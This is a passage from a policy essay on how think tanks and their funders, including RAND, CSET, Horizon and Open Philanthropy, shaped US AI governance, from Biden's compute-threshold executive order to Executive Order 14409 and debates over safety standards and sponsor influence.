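| A safe harbour lets companies share safety problems | No equivalent in the reporting section |
| Sellers of synthetic genetic material identify customers and screen orders (two proposals) | Researchers with federal funding buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework |

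Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that the order captured all six recommendations. The order covered largely the same subjects but was weaker on almost every point. Alstott wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but the order only required companies to tell the government about it.

The threshold for clusters was also much looser than it looks. The best training chips of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so reaching 10^20 would have taken about 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure. The owner of a cluster of 10,000 such chips would not have had to report it, even though running it at full capacity for just under four months would have provided the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable.

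Accounts differ on how much of the order RAND wrote. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting requirements. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND's purpose is to do research and share it. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

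These statements can all be true, since RAND's staff could have drafted text even if its president did not. Days before the signing, Matheny told the RAND meeting that its analyses had informed "a key executive action". This is good evidence that RAND contributed, but it does not show how much of the final wording came from RAND.

The shared figure of 10^26 is not conclusive evidence either, because Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had used the same number as an example in July 2023. Officials could have taken it from them, from RAND or from both. The drafts would be better evidence. In September 2024, Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail and supply documents.

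Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the threshold remained in use. The diffusion rule used a similar one for model weights, and California used 10^26 in its 2025 law. When Alstott proposed the number, it was several times the computing used to train any earlier AI system, so it covered no existing model.

### Standing in Washington since 2025

The rescission was part of a wider change. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But researchers who could present their subject as competition with China still had an audience. That May the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked for the US AI Safety Institute to have a larger role in assessing Chinese AI (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand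 AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025).

The next change followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but pulled back because he worried it would hurt American competitiveness (Mondaq, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He signed a similar order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

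Under the new order, developers may voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a new model before its wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that models qualify based on a classified test of their hacking ability rather than a count of operations. It finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, and describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. It also notes that the government has gone beyond voluntary measures by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

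*Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), by specialists at the Atlantic Council, attributes much of the new caution to Mythos. Nitansha Bansal thinks the order could mark a formal move from pursuing innovation whatever the risks to pursuing it cautiously. Tess deBlanc-Knowles warns that it sets up a second testing track alongside the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had led such work, so companies may not know which agency to deal with. Steven Tiell objects that hospitals, utilities and Congress will have to act on classified assessments they cannot check.

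The field has regained some of its standing, but unevenly. Specialists in hacking, chips and China have more to offer this administration than those who study alignment. Secret tests also favour researchers with security clearances, which most academics and nearly all foreigners lack.

### The dispute over sponsors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December it described a second route, through RAND, from the same funder to the White House. Critics feared that the network was drawing attention away from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and that it would lead to rules that large AI companies could afford but small rivals could not.

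Open Philanthropy has financial links to AI companies. It was an early backer of OpenAI, and Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of its money, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was a trustee of the body that helps oversee Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that placing such fellows in Congress to work on AI law was "a conflict of interest".

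Some of the charges are overstated. In his letter, Cruz wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. He also describes Matheny as a current trustee, although Anthropic says Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz's investment also can't explain why CSET started working on chip controls, because CSET was publishing on chips before Anthropic existed.

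Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. It does not screen applicants for their views. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He will not profit personally from the stake, but while the charity holds it, the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

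Like Open Philanthropy, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures has helped staff the government. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures indirectly paid the salaries of people working in the White House science office. Schmidt, who had chaired the national commission on AI, had large investments in AI companies.

### Has the safety community lowered safety standards?

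Cruz accused the network of wanting too much control over AI. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, make nearly the opposite complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have weakened the standards that military systems used to meet.

Khlaaf and Myers West start from the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, experts measure a risk and public institutions decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Nobody has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists have used their own judgement instead, citing a supposed race with China and speculative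 dangers to humanity as reasons to accept more risk.

They call the next step "safety revisionism", in which developers keep the terms of safety engineering but change their meaning. A traditional safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Many industries express the target as a number. For example, an emergency shutdown system at the third of four standard levels may fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. Engineers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure to demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone. AI companies have instead offered to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability.

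Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about the vocabulary. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a target, while engineers use one to show that a system meets a target set beforehand. They are less persuasive about who lowered military standards. They observe that a Pentagon task force on generative AI chose to evaluate general capabilities instead of starting from established defence methods, but Pentagon officials eager to adopt AI had their own reasons to prefer quick tests. They also group companies with safety nonprofits, though their interests differ, since a company may sell models to the armed forces while some of the nonprofits want to halt frontier development.

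Capability tests and traditional safety cases can also serve different purposes. A developer deciding whether to release a general model can't foresee every use, so it makes sense to test what a criminal could do with it. An army that wants the model to help choose targets knows how it will be used and can demand a safety case for that use. The danger that Khlaaf and Myers West describe arises when the army accepts the developer's test as a substitute.

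Cybersecurity Dive reported that respondents to the IST survey also feared that the government's reliance on industry expertise invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They attributed this reliance to years of underinvestment in testing, which leaves officials unable to verify what companies claim about their models. On this view, because only the company knows whether its claims are true, it can gain influence without paying a think tank or placing a fellow.

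### Questions, findings and access

Sponsors could affect which questions researchers ask, what they find, and whose work gets attention. The evidence is strongest on the choice of questions, because funders publish their criteria. Coefficient Giving's last call on AI governance excluded work with little relevance to global catastrophe. But it is hard to tell whether funding changed what researchers studied, because a donor may have found people who already shared its interests, and research that nobody funded leaves no record.

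Sponsors do not always determine the conclusions of the research they pay for. Open Philanthropy justified its first grant to CSET partly by arguing that American officials cared too much about technological superiority. CSET then became best known for work on chip controls, which protect that superiority. This is only weak evidence of CSET's independence from its sponsor, because many effective altruists also support the controls as a way to limit dangerous AI in China.

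There is much less evidence that sponsors change findings. In medicine, reviewers have compared large numbers of drug trials and found that those funded by manufacturers more often reach favourable conclusions. AI governance has too few studies of the same question to make a similar comparison.

One case is evidence against sponsor influence. At the 2023 hearing, Alstott told senators that existing AI models could help non-state actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Four months later, RAND published its attack-planning experiment, in which chatbots gave no significant advantage. By then, RAND had taken millions of dollars from a funder worried about this same danger. A single case cannot rule out bias elsewhere, particularly in unpublished studies.

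Money affects who is present when officials need advice. Only a group that can pay a specialist's salary for a year can offer that person to a senator for free. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, besides those in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce. Two of the three think tanks at the September 2023 hearing, RAND and CSET, had received large sums from Open Philanthropy. AI companies, though, hardly need a sponsor to reach officials. Six days before the hearing, senators had met privately with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates.

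Having a fellow in a congressional office does not necessarily change the law. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The Senate added the measure to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final act.

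### What the safeguards cover

Think tanks rely mainly on disclosure, review and a mixture of sponsors to limit sponsors' influence. A footnote to Alstott's testimony lists RAND's rules: quality checks on research publications, staff training, screening of projects for conflicts of interest, mandatory disclosure, and publication of each study's sources of funding. It also states that the testimony "is not a research publication". Testimony may therefore receive less scrutiny than a research report, even though it reaches senators more directly and few of them will read the report. Advice on a draft order or a phone call to a former colleague leaves even less for a reviewer to check.

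Disclosure works only if the public can learn the donor's name. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon, based on tax filings. More than half came from charities that run donor-advised funds, and these charities don't have to name the original donor.

Outside reviewers can catch weak arguments, and RAND's were supposed to do so for *AI Security Priorities*, which had three authors who worked for a security company. But reviewers cannot easily tell whether someone with a different sponsor would have asked a better question. Funding from several sources makes it easier to refuse a donor, but it protects less if the donors share an outlook, as several of the field's largest private donors do.

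None of these rules helps an official who receives conflicting claims from a company and a think tank and cannot test either. To test such claims, the government needs its own laboratories and specialists. Order 14409 gives agencies more testing to do, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated.
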